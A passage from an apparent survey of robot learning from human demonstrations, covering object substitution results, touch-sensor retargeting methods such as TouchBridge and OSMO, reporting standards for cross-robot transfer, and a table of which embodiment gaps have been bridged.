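| L2 | Loose tea leaves | 39% | 56% |
| L3 | Matcha powder, which needs mixing instead of steeping | 29% | 29% |

The policies handled a new layout and a similar object, but did worse when they had to use an object in a different way. XSkill accounts for most of that drop. The other three averaged 33% at L2 and 29% at L3, so their scores started lower and could not fall as far. Each task had only one substitution per level, so it is hard to know how far the result extends to other substitutions.

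The robot rarely learned a new task just from watching a person. Without any robot demonstrations of the new tasks, the best success rate was 13% among 15 policies in simulation and 29% among four policies on the real robot.

In this study's simulation tests, pretraining on the paired recordings raised the success rate of GR00T-N1.6 from 21% to 67%, but that of π0.5 only from 80% to 85%, and it lowered that of RDT-1B from 35% to 21%. Testing a single model could therefore have suggested a large gain, a small gain or a loss. Even the large gain does not show that the human video helped, because the baseline omitted both the human and robot halves of the pairs. A better baseline would omit only the human half.

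### Force, touch and fingertips

None of these tests measured how hard the robot pressed. *TactiDex* (2026) points out that copying a hand's geometry does not guarantee the same force or pressure distribution, so a robot may crush or drop an object even with its fingers in roughly the right places.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TouchBridge*, recorded touch directly. People wore gloves with an array of sensors on each fingertip. The robot's hands, which have 20 degrees of freedom each, carried sensors with the same layout. If sensing point $m$ on a fingertip is at position $r_m$ and gives a reading of $s_m$, the centre of contact is

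$$\mu=\frac{\sum_m s_m r_m}{\sum_m s_m}$$

Readings of 1 and 3 from points 4 mm apart put the centre 3 mm from the weaker reading.

To convert a human pose, the program searches for the robot pose that minimises

$$E=E_{\text{pose}}+a\,E_{\text{touch}}+b\,E_{\text{spacing}}+E_{\text{limits}}$$

The first term keeps the robot's fingertips close to the person's, the second matches their contact points, the third preserves the spacing between fingers in contact, and the last keeps the motion smooth and within the robot's limits. The weights $a$ and $b$ set how much the second and third terms count. When a finger touches something, the program cuts the weight on that finger's pose to 15% of its usual value, so that contact matters more. It also moves the target up to 1 cm past the point of contact, depending on how hard the person pressed, so that the robot's finger presses on the object instead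 of stopping at its surface.

The researchers trained policies to turn a page, screw in a light bulb, squeeze sauce onto bread and pick up a fragile egg roll. Each policy had 60 demonstrations and 20 trials per task. DexPilot and UniDex are conversion methods that do not use touch.

| Training data | Average success | Error in the point of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Human motion, converted with touch | 72.5% | 4.7 mm |
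| Human motion, converted by DexPilot | 47.5% | 6.4 mm |
| Human motion, converted by UniDex | 30.0% | 7.7 mm |
| Robot's own demonstrations | 77.5% | – |

The contact errors come only from a simulation of the egg-roll task, but success on the real robot followed the same order. In 80 trials each, training on human demonstrations gave 58 successes and training on the robot's own demonstrations gave 62. That difference is too small to show that robot data is better, but there were too few trials to rule out a gap of 15 percentage points. Both sets had the same number of demonstrations, but a human one took about 12 seconds to collect and a robot one about 82, so human data might do better if collection time were equal.

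Zhang and colleagues used touch data only to convert the motion. The finished policy receives no touch readings, so it cannot detect by touch when an object starts to slip. The policy also needed a pretrained model, because the same network trained from scratch on the converted data succeeded only 6.2% of the time.

In *OSMO* (2025), the policy uses touch. The person and the robot wore the same glove, with 12 sensors on the fingertips and palm, and the robot learned from human demonstrations alone to do a wiping task that requires steady pressure. It succeeded 72% of the time, more often than policies that used only vision.

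Both systems rely on matching sensors, and existing videos of people don't include those sensor readings. Domae and colleagues warn that the same reading can mean different things on two robots, because its meaning depends on where the sensors are and how they measure. Others are trying to relax the requirement for matching sensors. *TacOT* (2026) learns from unpaired human and robot recordings, though it still measures fingertip force on both the human and the robot. *GIFT* (2026) uses a sensing glove to teach a robot hand that has no touch sensors.

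### The work that remains on the new robot

Domae and colleagues classified 21 systems and groups of methods by where most of the work remains when moving them to a new robot. The four categories were connecting plans to the robot's skills, aligning the model's output with the robot's controls, making stable contact, and stopping safely or recovering after a failure. They placed none of the 21 in the last category and concluded that safety and recovery are not yet a central research target for these models.

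Part of this result may come from how they classified the methods. When a method left work on both controls and contact, they recorded whichever had to come first. Recovery comes last, so it would rarely be recorded. The boundaries between categories were also uncertain. Three researchers working independently all chose the same category for only 10 of the 21 methods, although most of their disagreements were between neighbouring categories.

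Their check of what papers report is stronger evidence. For seven of the nine groups of methods they looked at, they could not find counts of safety stops, interventions or recoveries, so readers cannot tell how much of the success depended on people standing by. For three of the nine, they could not find enough detail about setup or calibration.

They propose a report card that includes the data from the new robot, the parts of the model that changed, the calibration, the resets and the interventions. It keeps trials used to improve the system separate from those used to measure it. They also suggest plotting success against one measure of effort, such as the number of demonstrations on the new robot. A single success rate would not distinguish a method that reaches 70% on the pens after 10 demonstrations from one that reaches 70% after 400.

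The card also records why attempts failed. The gripper might reach for a pencil instead of a pen, which is a failure of perception. It might move twice as far as intended because its controller scales commands differently. The person's grasp might be out of its reach, or the gripper might grasp the pen correctly but let it slip. More human video could help the robot tell a pen from a pencil but would not correct the scale of the commands.

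### Which gaps methods have bridged

The table sorts the gaps by the evidence so far. "Repeatedly" means that several methods have bridged the gap on real robots, not that any method will do so every time.

| Gap | Bridged so far | Main evidence or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the actor | Repeatedly | Edited images and aligned features both raise success |
| New objects and places that only people showed | Repeatedly | Co-trained robots handle them more often |
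| Path of the wrist | Repeatedly | More human video lowers the error, though slowly |
| Working speed | Partly | Matching by progress helps, but long pauses and repeated steps still cause errors |
| Large changes of viewpoint | Partly | Models have to guess at hidden surfaces |
| A different strategy | Partly | 53% with RHyME against 92% with correct pairs |
| Finger contact and force | Partly, with touch sensors | Success close to that from robot data on four tasks |
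| Force from ordinary video | Not yet | The images barely change with grip |
| Objects that work in a different way | Not yet | Success falls even after ten robot demonstrations |
| Safe recovery after failure | Not yet | Few papers report it |

The gaps in the last three rows are physically possible to close. The robot in *TouchBridge* could screw in a bulb and lift an egg roll, so its hands could apply suitable forces, but ordinary video does not record those forces. Data on recovery is also scarce, because demonstrations usually end in success and seldom show what to do about a dropped pen. Domae and colleagues recommend recording failed attempts and recoveries along with successes. Using an unfamiliar kind of object seems to depend more on method than on data, since the policies in *The Imitator Game* had robot demonstrations and still did worse.

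A designer can often separate these cases by having a person operate the robot remotely. If the operator can complete the task, the body is capable, and the learner lacks data or a good method. Failure is harder to interpret, because the controls may be awkward or the operator unskilled. A low feasibility score is not conclusive either, so the designer has to look for another strategy that produces the same effect, such as carrying the pens one at a time. If none exists, as with the bishop and the square of the wrong colour, more demonstrations will not help, and the designer has to change the robot or the task.
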